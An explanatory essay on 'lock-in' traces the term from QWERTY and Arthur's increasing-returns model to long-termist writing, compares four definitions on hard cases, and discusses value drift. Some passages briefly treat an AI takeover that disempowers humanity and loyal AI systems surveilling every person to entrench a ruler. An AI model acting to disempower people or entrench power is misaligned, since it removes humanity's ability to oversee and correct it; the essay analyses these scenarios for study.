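# Value lock-in, institutional lock-in and power lock-in: what the terms mean and how permanent each can be

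## Where the idea of lock-in comes from, and the three things said to be locked in

Lock-in is a state of affairs that is very unlikely to change once a society reaches it. Economists in the 1980s used the word for technologies that stay dominant because so many people already use them. Writers on the long-term future have since applied it to whole societies, mainly to the values that guide powerful people, the institutions a society runs on, and the distribution of power.

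Japan under the Tokugawa family is a useful example of a society that changed little. From 1603 until the 1860s, the head of the family held the office of shogun, the military ruler who governed in the emperor's name. Some 260 regional lords ran their own domains but had to spend every other year or so in the capital, Edo, where the shogun could watch them. Official teaching, much of it Confucian, ranked people by birth and prized loyalty to superiors. The government forbade Japanese subjects to travel abroad and limited foreign trade to a few ports. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) recounts that the government also suppressed guns almost completely until an American fleet arrived in 1853, then rearmed, presumably for fear of well-equipped outsiders. The shogunate had ended by 1868.

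Suppose the fleet had never come, and Japan had stopped changing for good. What exactly would have stopped?

Value lock-in is the lock-in of the goals and moral standards that people in power act on. If Japan's values had been locked in, every later ruler, whatever his family or title, would have gone on treating inherited rank as the proper order of things. A farmer who privately thought rank absurd would have made no difference unless he, or someone who agreed with him, came to power.

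Or the institutions might have been locked in, meaning the rules, offices and procedures by which a society runs its affairs. Institutional lock-in would have kept the shogunate, the domains, the compulsory stays in Edo and the closed ports. The system could have continued as the officeholders changed, and even after everyone stopped believing in the reasons for it.

Power is the ability to decide what happens, even when other people would have decided differently. Under power lock-in, the Tokugawa and the great lords would have kept roughly the shares of power they held in 1700, even if they had abolished the shogunate and ruled as a parliament instead.

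### Keyboards and small events

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economist Paul David (1985) asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard spells QWERTY. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had built a typewriter whose typebars jammed when they struck in quick succession, and he rearranged its alphabetical keys until the typebars jammed less. E. Remington and Sons took on the machine in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs that avoided the jamming problem were already on sale. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

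David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was taught from the start on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to train on the machines that offices owned. Each new QWERTY typist therefore made QWERTY machines a slightly better purchase, and each machine sold made learning QWERTY slightly more useful. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine was getting cheaper, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. David called the result "locked in" and the kind of history that leads to it path-dependent. Path dependence means that a later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives railway gauge as another example. More than half of the world's railway routes use rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because George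 Stephenson had worked with that width on coal tramways near Newcastle, although engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge.

W. Brian Arthur supplied the mathematics, in a working paper and then in a journal article. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars have just arrived and nobody cares which side of the road to drive on. Once one side gets far enough ahead by luck, everybody drives on it. In the paper's model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable to everyone with each person who adopts it.

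In a small version with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a buyer's favourite technology is initially worth 10 to her and the other 7.5. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 1 to its value. Three buyers who favour A arrive first, followed by three who favour B.

| Buyer | Favours | Value of A to her | Value of B to her | Chooses | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
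| 2 | A | 11 | 7.5 | A | 2 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 7.5 | A | 3 |
| 4 | B | 10.5 | 10 | A | 4 |
| 5 | B | 11.5 | 10 | A | 5 |
| 6 | B | 12.5 | 10 | A | 6 |

The fourth buyer prefers B but takes A, because three people had already chosen it. From then on nobody will choose B, and A's advantage grows with each adoption. If the same six people arrived in the opposite order, with the same tastes and the same technologies to choose from, all six would choose B. A subsidy for B of just over half a point would have changed the fourth buyer's choice. After the sixth adoption, it would take more than 3.5 points to win over even a buyer who prefers B, and another point for each adoption after that. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) likewise concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily shift a market that has locked in.

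*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short mathematical note, calculates how much early buyers matter by treating the competition as a case of gambler's ruin, the old problem of two players who bet until one is broke. If each buyer is equally likely to be of either type, A's lead goes up or down by one with each purchase, as if on a coin toss, until one technology is three ahead. In the standard solution, if a lead of *m* decides the contest and A is *x* ahead, A's chance of winning is (*x* + *m*) / (2*m*). With *m* = 3, A starts with a chance of one half. A first buyer who favours A raises that to two thirds, a second raises it to five sixths, and a third ends the contest. From an even start, the contest takes nine buyers on average.

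The effect is weaker when each adoption adds less. In Puffert's version of Arthur's table, a buyer's favourite starts two points ahead, compared with 2.5 here, but it takes ten adoptions to add one point, so one technology has to be more than 20 adoptions ahead before everyone picks it. The first buyer then raises the chance that their choice wins only from 50 to about 52 per cent, and the race lasts about 440 buyers on average. The winner still depends on chance, but on the preferences of many buyers rather than the first one alone.

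Arthur also gave a case in which the winner is a bad choice. All buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B is worth 4 at first and gains 3. Each new buyer does best by choosing A, so nobody adopts B. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if buyers had chosen it instead. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that an owner of B would foresee this, sell it below cost to the first buyers and make the money back later. On their view, a bad outcome should last only where fixing it costs more than it is worth. Puffert replies that buyers and sellers of a new technology often cannot foresee such an outcome.

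Liebowitz and Margolis also found that the tests showing August Dvorak's keyboard layout to be far superior to QWERTY were dubious, and they cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at two to six per cent at most. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) adds that QWERTY was about as good a solution to the early jamming problem as its designers could have found in 1873. QWERTY is therefore a weaker example of a market stuck with the wrong product than its fame suggests. It may also be a weaker example of path dependence, if it won simply because it was the best system on sale. Puffert thinks this depends on how much early typing instruction came from the manufacturers and how much from independent schools that taught on QWERTY, a question Liebowitz and Margolis left open.

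### The word moves to the long-term future

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom doesn't use the word "lock-in" in the paper, but he says that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

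Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, made the word central to his account of existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Losing that potential, he wrote, "means getting locked into a bad set of futures", whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a lasting dystopia. The physicist Jess Riedel connected the word to Bostrom's idea in *Value lock-in notes* (2021), where he asked whether a stable, goal-directed AI could fix its own values permanently. According to Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, Riedel calls values locked in if they belong to a singleton run by such an AI and do not change over time.

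William MacAskill devoted a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to value lock-in. He compares present-day society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may at some point cool and set (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, 2022). His historical parallel is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period when rival philosophies competed until Confucianism won out. Ideological change was still possible after that, but much harder. The Crooked Timber post points out that historians also call this the Warring States period, so the variety MacAskill admires came with relentless war.

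Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman first posted *AGI and Lock-in* in October 2022, and Forethought, a research organisation, released it the following year. The paper claims that, with sufficiently advanced AI, people could build institutions that would pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls the term "lock-in" awkward and now prefers the title phrase, by which he means contingent effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change its expected value. His phrase returns to David's vocabulary, but "lock-in" is still in use. The *Value lock-in* topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, lists posts as recent as September 2026.

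Arthur's model covers only part of what these later writers have in mind, because it doesn't include a ruler. Nobody planned or enforced QWERTY's dominance; people kept choosing it because others had. A singleton could last because someone wants it to and can stop everyone else from ending it. The timescales also differ greatly, since QWERTY has lasted about a century and the later writers discuss lock-in lasting millions of years.

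### Why artificial general intelligence comes into it

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks why the emperors and dictators who wanted to keep things as they were forever could not do it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list several causes: outsiders invaded, new technologies favoured new ways of living, leaders died and left power to people with other ideas, and soldiers or officials turned on the regime they were supposed to protect. The Tokugawa ruled for two and a half centuries through fifteen shoguns, each of whom depended on other people to carry out his orders.

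Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would remove some of these causes. The term means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Such a system could hold a detailed understanding of somebody's goals and apply it to cases that person never imagined, which a written text cannot do. Because it would be digital, its owners could copy it exactly and store the copies in many places. If each of three copies independently has a 1 per cent chance of an error at some point in the data, the chance that most of them are wrong there is about 0.03 per cent, and it falls very fast as copies are added. An institution could also hand its work to such systems, which do not age and need not have interests of their own. MacAskill imagines an AGI that enforces a constitution. Its keepers could reload the original version whenever they suspected that its successors had strayed, much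 as if Americans could still ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant.

These arguments are about what would be feasible, and some are stronger than others. Death may matter less than it seems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. They consider the argument about storing information solid, but they are less sure that an AGI would keep its original goals. To be useful, it would have to keep learning about the world, and some of what it learned might change its values if they are as entangled with the rest of its thinking as human values seem to be.

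## Four ways to define lock-in, tested on hard cases

Lock-in roughly means that something is very unlikely to change. That description doesn't distinguish a society that is unable to change from one that could change but never does, or a society that stays the same for a very long time from one that keeps changing toward an end somebody settled long before. Writers on lock-in have built four main definitions from these ideas, which give different answers about some of the cases people worry about most.

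### Inability

Ord's definition is the closest to the everyday meaning of a lock. In *The Precipice*, he writes of key aspects of a civilisation's future being locked in so that they are "almost impossible to change" (quoted in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*). The EA Forum topic page on value lock-in has a stricter definition, under which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

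Human extinction fits easily, and Ord counts it as lock-in. Once everybody is dead, nobody can reverse it.

Living rulers are a harder case. MacAskill objects in his Forethought essay that powerful people may keep shaping a society in the same way indefinitely, even though they could change their minds at any time. He thinks such cases are among the main ones that the word "lock-in" should cover. Elsewhere in the essay, he imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to copy his own mind and staff the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. The copies could have voted to dissolve the Soviet Union at any time, but they would have had all of Stalin's reasons for keeping it.

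Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject the definition for a related reason. They point out in their Forethought paper that using it requires deciding whose options count and what those options are, which gets difficult with beings designed to dislike certain changes. One designer could protect a constitution by leaving out the amendment procedure. Another could keep the procedure but staff the government with AI systems that will never want to use it. The constitution is equally safe either way, but only the first government is unable to amend it. In 2023, Finnveden told Future Matters, a newsletter about the long-term future, that he saw little sense in a strong distinction here between not wanting a change and not being able to make one.

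A defender of Ord could reply that the rulers' freedom doesn't matter, because everybody else is stuck. A factory worker governed by copies of Stalin would find the regime almost impossible to change. The case then counts as lock-in, but only if we exclude the rulers from the people whose options count, and that exclusion needs a justification. The difference between "can't" and "won't" is important when we decide whether to argue with a ruler or blame him, but it matters much less for deciding whether the future is settled.

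### Persistence

In the Future Matters interview, Finnveden defined lock-in by time instead. He said a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time, and he called this "predictable stability". The definition applies whether the property lasts because nobody can change it or because nobody wants to.

Lamerton, the founder of Formation Research, offers a definition for people who want to measure lock-in. A feature *x* is locked in if it stays constant, within error bounds, from a time *t*₁ to a much later time *t*₂. The error bounds are the range of conditions in which we would still call the feature fundamentally the same, and researchers have to set them for each study. One of Lamerton's examples is the Great Wall of China, which by this definition has been locked in for 2,600 years. It is still the Great Wall even if 0.1 per cent of its parts have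 moved or changed. Researchers can't measure something like values directly, so they would first have to find a measurable stand-in.

How long the wall has lasted depends heavily on those bounds. Most of the wall that tourists visit dates from the Ming dynasty, which began in 1368, and earlier states built separate walls, often along different lines. At best, northern China has had one frontier wall or another for 2,600 years.

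Finnveden's definition depends on how likely something is to last, while Lamerton's depends on whether it actually lasts. A dynasty that survived for a thousand years through repeated luck would count as locked in under Lamerton's definition but not under Finnveden's, because no well-informed person would have expected it to last at the start. In a later post on the online forum LessWrong, Lamerton gives the time scale as centuries, millennia or longer and admits that the definition is "a bit vague".

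MacAskill objects to defining lock-in as persistence because whether a society counts as locked in then depends on how much detail is used to describe it. His example of too little detail is a "common-sense utopia". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes this as a society of a hundred billion very happy people, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with many different cultures and science still advancing. If it lasts for thousands of years, "society is a common-sense utopia" stays true throughout, yet few people would call such a society locked in. With too much detail, the definition can miss a society that is stuck. Suppose an economy swings between an output of 100 and an output of 60 every ten years, forever, whatever anyone does. Its output never stays constant, so on a strict reading nothing is locked in, although the society is plainly stuck.

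One answer is to let a feature persist within a range instead of at a point. Output is then locked in between 60 and 100, or the cycle itself is the feature that lasts. MacAskill mentions some mathematical versions in a note in Forethought's series. In a Markov process, where the chance of each next state depends only on the present state, an absorbing state is one that the process never leaves. A dynamical system can have an attracting fixed point, where nearby paths converge and remain. Both are stricter than Finnveden's "very probable", since the chance of leaving is zero. The utopia is a problem only if one insists on a single answer for the whole society, because its prosperity could be locked in while its art, religion and politics stayed open.

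MacAskill's more serious objection is that a society can settle its long-term future even if its present institutions don't last. Suppose that either the United States or China becomes the world's one dominant power after somebody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that does what its makers intended. The winner's system of government might change so much over the following centuries that no regime would persist, but which country won could still make a large difference to how the world ends up.

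### Narrowing

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define an important feature of the long-term future as locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterwards. The set of possibilities with more than a trivial probability must also be much smaller after that time. When the feature is the values of every powerful actor in a civilisation, they call it global value lock-in. Their examples of lock-in include extinction, and many independent groups setting out to colonise space in different directions until they can never again coordinate as a whole. The second example permanently rules out a single world order, even if none of the groups has fixed its values or government.

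Information theory measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread by multiplying each outcome's probability *p* by log₂(1/*p*) and adding up the results. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't use this measure, so it serves here only as an illustration. A fair coin toss has a value of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have a value of 2 bits. If an event leaves one of the four at 97 per cent and the others at 1 per cent each, the total falls to about 0.24 bits, with about 0.04 from the likely outcome and 0.07 from each of the others.

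| Long-run probabilities of four outcomes | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 bits |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1.85 bits |
| 49%, 49%, 1%, 1% | 1.14 bits |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 bits |

A drop from 2 bits to 0.24 is lock-in on almost any reading, while a drop to 1.85 is ordinary politics. The definition has no cut-off, so it doesn't settle whether an event counts as lock-in if it nearly rules out two of the four outcomes and leaves the other two equally likely.

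It also matters whose probabilities these are. If they were our own, a historian could lock in the future by finding a document that changed our estimates. If they were fully objective and the world is deterministic, every outcome would always have had a probability of 0 or 1, and nothing could ever become locked in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore use what they call a "pseudo-objective" probability, which is the one a hyper-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still having to treat things like the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. An official in Edo in 1750 might have felt certain that the shogunate would last forever, but the definition uses the probability assigned by the observer, who would have seen what tends to happen to closed countries when foreign fleets arrive.

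Our own uncertainty is separate from the observer's. Suppose we think a well-informed observer is equally likely to give a constitution a 99 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of lasting a million years. We would then put the chance that it lasts at about 60 per cent, but the chance that it is very stable, meaning that the observer would confidently expect it to last, at 50 per cent.

On this definition, nothing can lock in an outcome that was already inevitable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list several views on which the outcome is inevitable. Darwinian competition might drive intelligent life everywhere towards maximal reproduction, or moral reflection might reliably lead it to a single goal, such as the happiness of all creatures. If either view is right, the observer has been nearly certain from the start and no event has changed her mind, however stable the result. Another view is that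 nobody will ever be able to predict the next thousand years. If that is right, her uncertainty never shrinks. Lock-in in the narrowing sense is possible only if society could settle into any of several stable states and early events help to decide which.

The hegemon passes this test more easily than the test of persistence. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win the contest, and there are four possible final outcomes. If one country wins, the outcomes have chances of 45, 45, 5 and 5 per cent, and if the other wins, 5, 5, 45 and 45. Each outcome therefore has a 25 per cent chance before the contest. Whichever country wins, uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1.47, even if the winner's government is later overthrown many times. Whether a fall of about half a bit is "significant" is a matter of judgement.

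Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their definition fails to distinguish a rash decision to lock in one person's current best guess about society from a thoughtful society that has reflected on its values for a long time and remains open to changing its mind, but probably won't. In both cases, few possibilities are left. When Future Matters asked Finnveden how desirable lock-in would be, he said that "lock-in", at least as he and his co-authors define it, isn't a very useful category for judging that.

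The same difficulty arises in a study of beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model and its users all trying to estimate the same unknown number from noisy measurements. The language model learns from the users' beliefs, and the users learn from its answers. Each side treats the other as an independent source, so the same evidence gets counted repeatedly. The result depends on the product of the number of users, the weight the language model gives to each user's belief and the weight each user gives to its answers. If the product is above 1, the group grows ever more confident in a wrong number. With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 on each side are enough. If the product is below 1, the group finds the right number. The spread of the group's beliefs, which the paper also tracks as entropy, shrinks in either case as measurements accumulate,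 so a fall in uncertainty alone doesn't show whether the group is right.

The admission seems less damaging if the definition only has to identify when a future has become settled. Finnveden thinks some stable arrangements would be very good, such as institutions that make it hard for a small group to seize power. Once it's clear that an arrangement will last, one can ask separately whether people would endorse it after reflection or keep it only because someone forces them to.

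### Persistent path-dependence

MacAskill's preferred concept comes from an argument about what people today can usefully do. Some critics say that the effects of our actions wash out over very long periods, with extinction as the only exception. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill responds by looking for effects that meet three conditions. They could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently. They will, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, assuming that lifespan is long. And they change how good we should expect future civilisation to be, even in the very distant future.

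The conditions correspond to those that *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) uses to work out how much an action matters. Significance is the average value a state of affairs adds per unit of time, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how much of that value depends on the action. Suppose a reform adds 5 units of value a year for 1,000 years, or 5,000 units in total. If somebody else would have introduced the same reform a century later, the reformer is responsible for only the first hundred years, or 500 units.

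Even extinction is hard to judge on contingency, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos. If both chances are one half, our region stays empty in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements would be as good as we are on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears. Extinction still meets his conditions, but much of its effect is to change who lives here rather than to leave the region empty.

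The third condition is the hardest to meet. One objection is that nobody could know whether an American or a Chinese hegemon would lead to a better world in a million years. MacAskill replies that people who want to prevent an AI takeover already make judgements of this kind. An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so calling the takeover bad in the long run means judging that civilisation worse than ours. He sees no strong reason to allow that comparison but refuse the one between hegemons. Critics who accept one and rule out the other on principle are therefore inconsistent, though both comparisons may still be hard.

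Including value in the definition also has a drawback. If the whole world drove on the left for the next million years because of some small event today, the effect would be contingent and extremely persistent, but it would fail the third condition because it hardly matters which side people drive on. Excluding such cases suits someone deciding what to work on. It is less suitable for a historian, because two people with different moral views could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was persistent path-dependence.

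### The cases side by side

| Case | Inability | Persistence | Narrowing | Persistent path-dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes, if survival was still a real possibility | Yes, if avoidable, though other civilisations may fill the gap |
| Rulers who could change course but never will | No, unless only their subjects' options count | Yes | Yes, if other courses were open before | Yes, if their rise was avoidable and changes how good the future is |
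| Permanent boom and bust | Yes, if nobody can stop the cycle | Yes for the cycle, no for the level of output | Yes, if a steadier economy was possible before | Yes, if avoidable and bad enough to matter |
| A US or Chinese hegemon whose regime later changes greatly | No | No | Yes, if few enough final outcomes remain likely | Yes, if the winner changes how good the future is |
| An outcome that was inevitable all along | Yes | Yes, if it lasts | No | No |
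| The Great Wall | No | Yes | No | No |

The Great Wall counts as locked in only under the persistence definition, because a government could knock it down and its survival determines nothing important about the long-term future. Lamerton accepts that the wall is probably irrelevant to that future, and wants lock-in research to concentrate on features of human culture, such as values and the way power works.

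The case of the inevitable outcome splits the four definitions into two pairs. Inability and persistence depend only on what can or will happen to a society from now on, while narrowing and persistent path-dependence also depend on what could have happened instead. Whether a permanent tyranny was inevitable may not matter to someone who has to live under it, but it matters to someone hoping to prevent one, because trying to prevent an inevitable tyranny would be pointless.

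### Whether the word is worth keeping

MacAskill calls the narrowing definition the best he knows of, but he also uses it to criticize the term "lock-in". Nobody has specified what counts as "notable" uncertainty or how large a "significant" reduction has to be, so no clear line separates lock-in from other path-dependence. Lock-in is basically a large amount of predictable path-dependence. In a note in the Forethought series, he adds that the term caused a lot of confusion while he was drafting the essay and may lead people to underestimate how much they could achieve by changing the world's course. He keeps the term only as a simplification.

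The bit measure supports his view. In the hegemon example, the result of the contest removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the final outcome. This is also how much an observer learns about the final outcome from learning who won, which is called mutual information. It would be zero if the winner made no difference to the odds. So the average amount of narrowing and the strength of the dependence are the same number, and "lock-in" refers to the high end of the scale.

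But many useful words name the high end of a scale. "Drought" is useful even though no exact shortage of rain defines it. Lamerton concedes in the LessWrong post that persistent path-dependence may be the more precise term, but keeps "lock-in" because it is succinct. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought published five months after MacAskill's essay, also uses "lock-in" again, to mean that civilisation reaches either a state it will almost certainly never leave or that state's basin of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same place, as a ball released anywhere on the sides of a valley rolls to the bottom. This is a persistence definition that also covers a society already heading towards its final state. It would cover the hegemon only if the victory led almost certainly to one kind of final state, and it would still include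 an outcome that was inevitable all along.

### The working definition

From here on, lock-in means an event after which some feature of society is very likely to stay within a much narrower range than was open before. "Very likely" refers to the odds that the well-informed observer would give. The comparison of before and after comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, and it excludes outcomes that were already inevitable. Because the feature only has to stay within a range, a permanent cycle of boom and bust can count. Rulers who could change course but won't also count, since the definition doesn't require anyone to be unable to change the feature. Nor does it require the result to be good or bad, so people can agree that something is locked in while disagreeing about whether that is good. A hegemon whose government keeps changing counts if the changes stay within a much narrower range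 than was open before the contest, but otherwise its victory is ordinary path-dependence.

The definition sets no threshold for "very likely" or "much narrower", and whether a feature counts as locked in can depend on how finely one describes it. The event may also be gradual, with no clear date. MacAskill imagines leaders who secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. The definition also doesn't specify how long the feature has to stay within its range. Suppose that in 1640, soon after the Japanese government had closed most of its ports, the observer would have given a Tokugawa a 90 per cent chance of being shogun a century later and a 1 per cent chance of being shogun a thousand years later. The family's hold on the office would then have been close to locked in over a century, but not over a thousand years.

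## Value lock-in: whose values, and what counts as the same values

Values are harder to track over time than who holds an office. A Tokugawa was shogun in 1640, and an observer a century later could check whether the family still held the office. But people in the same society want different things and don't always say what they want, and a value can keep its name while its meaning changes.

In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define global value lock-in as a narrowing of the values of powerful actors. Before lock-in, these actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will adopt values outside it. The lock-in is permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also count lock-in that ends sooner, provided it lasts millions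 of years or more and makes a large difference to how good the distant future is.

Values can be locked in even if powerful actors disagree with each other. Suppose twenty ideologies compete until only two are left, each backed by a bloc of countries. Values are locked in if nobody with power will ever adopt one of the other eighteen. But counting ideologies is a crude way to decide whether a subset is "much-reduced", because it ignores how much the survivors differ. Far more is still at stake if they are liberalism and fascism than if they are two varieties of liberalism.

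The word "any" makes the definition hard to meet. If each of fifty powerful actors independently has a 1 per cent chance of straying outside the subset during some period, the chance that at least one strays is about 39 per cent. To bring that down to 10 per cent, each actor's chance would have to be about 0.2 per cent. A single world ruler five times as likely to stray as each of those actors would still have only a 1 per cent chance of straying.

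### Whose values count

The definition doesn't specify who is powerful, but the paper's later argument suggests that it means whoever can affect what happens. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance and as many loyal AI systems as it needs. These systems produce its energy, run its administration and command its army, so a general strike wouldn't harm it. If it feared active resistance, it could assign an AI system to watch each person. Its subjects could then believe whatever they liked without changing the future, so the definition wouldn't count their values, however much those values may matter morally.

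Few rulers have been independent of their subjects. Japanese farmers in 1700 had no say in government, but they had a little power as a group because their rice fed the samurai, and a lord who taxed them too heavily risked a revolt or abandoned fields. Technology that made rulers independent of their subjects could therefore lock in values without changing anybody's mind. If one of ten armed factions with different values disarms the rest, everyone still wants what they wanted before, but only the winning faction has the power to act on its values.

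The electorate is a powerful actor, at least where elections decide something, though a single voter makes almost no difference. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could make revolution impossible and still let the population change the system by voting. The electorate's values can shift as young voters replace those who die, even if no individual changes their mind, unless someone has designed the young to agree with their rulers.

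### Four meanings of "values"

"Values" can mean what people say they value, what powerful actors really aim for, what people have written into laws or AI systems, or the ends that outcomes serve, regardless of what anyone intended. Any of these can stay fixed while the others change.

Saparmurat Niyazov became head of the Communist Party in Soviet Turkmenistan in 1985. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he ruled the independent country as a nationalist until his death in 2006. He almost completely changed the values he professed while apparently keeping the aim of staying in power.

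Alabama's constitution of 1901 forbade the legislature to legalise marriage between black and white people. The US Supreme Court made such bans unenforceable in 1967, but the written value stayed in the constitution for another 33 years, until about 60 per cent of voters chose to remove it in 2000.

A written value enforced by machines could be more dangerous. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe two countries that verifiably bind their automated militaries to a treaty. The treaty could stay in force indefinitely, even if both governments' aims changed and both countries came to regret it.

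*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar scenario within a single country. In 2050, AI systems still allocate resources by the values people gave them in 2026, although people's values have since changed. Citizens still vote and representatives still approve budgets, but the outcomes follow the old objectives. The scenario is speculative, and its support comes from a simulation rather than from any real government. Still, it shows why a healthy-looking election doesn't prove that outcomes follow the voters' current values.

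Global value lock-in concerns the aims of powerful actors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say an AGI has a goal if it systematically picks actions that serve that goal, and any failures are accidental rather than the result of working against it. We can judge rulers' aims in much the same way, but different aims often lead to the same action. Until 1991, Niyazov would have obeyed Moscow whether he cared more about promoting communism or staying in power, so it was hard to tell from his behaviour which mattered more to him.

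The economist Robin Hanson also uses the term to refer to aims. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he takes it to mean that the values controlling actions stop changing. He objects that firms, cities, nations and software can last indefinitely, yet their values often change. An immortal ruler might therefore still change his aims. *Understanding value change* discusses the separate question of whether moral values themselves can change, as opposed to the values people hold. A society could lock in its approval of slavery even if slavery has always been wrong.

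### Rules, principles and procedures

Even if we know a ruler's aims perfectly, we still have to decide when a later aim counts as the same one. The TU Delft page *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives examples of how values change. Privacy used to be about having one's own space and is now mainly about personal data. Car designers used to put drivers and passengers first, but now give equal weight to the safety of other road users. The European Union came to interpret animal welfare as ruling out battery cages for hens.

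Whether a value survived such a change depends on whether it was a specific rule, a broad principle or a procedure for revising values. It is easy to tell whether a rule against battery cages has lasted, because the law either allows them or doesn't. A principle such as animal welfare can survive many changes in the rules. But how people act also depends on how they rank their principles. A government that has always valued both liberty and security can start locking up its critics while still valuing both, if it begins to put security first.

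A procedure can stay fixed while the values it produces keep changing. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill counts values that include a method for their own revision among those that might persist. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could preserve goals such as making future decisions democratically. If only democratic decision-making were locked in, a future majority could still choose almost any policy, so policies wouldn't be locked in unless voters could be relied on to keep making similar choices. If a majority could vote to abolish voting, even the procedure might not last.

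MacAskill suggests that the American Founders may turn out to have locked in some of their values. They wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and those values have persisted "in modified but recognisable form" and gained power. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AGI then enforces institutions based on those values, the Founders will have steered the long-term future in a direction they would have preferred.

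Whether the American Founders' values have lasted depends on whether those values were specific rules or broader principles. If they were rules, many have already gone. The Constitution of 1787 counted three fifths of a state's enslaved people when allotting seats in Congress, and most states let only men who owned property or paid taxes vote. If they were principles, such as government by consent and individual rights, then abolition and votes for women look like better ways of applying them. But a principle can be so broad that almost any future America would fit it.

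Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also consider how to tell whether an AI system's values have drifted when it learns new facts and then judges a case differently. They suggest several signs of drift. One is that the new judgement plainly contradicts values the original system had stated clearly. Another is that the original system, given a short but faithful summary of the new view, would be confident that its successor had broken a rule it never wanted broken. Drift is also likely if the judgement depends on something the system itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

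We can apply the test of asking the original holders of the values to the Founders, at least in imagination. In 1776 John Adams opposed loosening the property qualification for voting in Massachusetts, warning, among other things, that women would demand a vote. If he had read a summary of modern election law, he would probably have concluded that someone had broken an important rule. But the Founders' generation would not have given a single answer, since New Jersey's constitution of the same year let women with enough property vote, and they did so until 1807.

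Another approach is to decide in advance what would count as losing the value. For free speech, a law making it a crime to criticise the government seems a reasonable sign of loss. But Congress passed the Sedition Act in 1798, when Adams was president, and prosecutors used it against his critics until it expired in 1801. Under a strict test, free speech would have counted as lost within a decade of entering the Constitution, so the test also has to allow for lapses and state how long they may last.

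Even values that pass every test might have survived without the Founders. Britain became a liberal democracy without setting out its constitution in a single document. If America would have ended up with much the same values anyway, the Founders didn't lock them in.

### The zealot who edits his own mind

People may one day be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. MacAskill thinks this will be easiest for digital people, whose code could be edited, and that neuroscience might eventually make it possible for biological people too. He imagines a religious zealot who makes himself completely certain that his religion is true, so that no new evidence could rationally change his mind.

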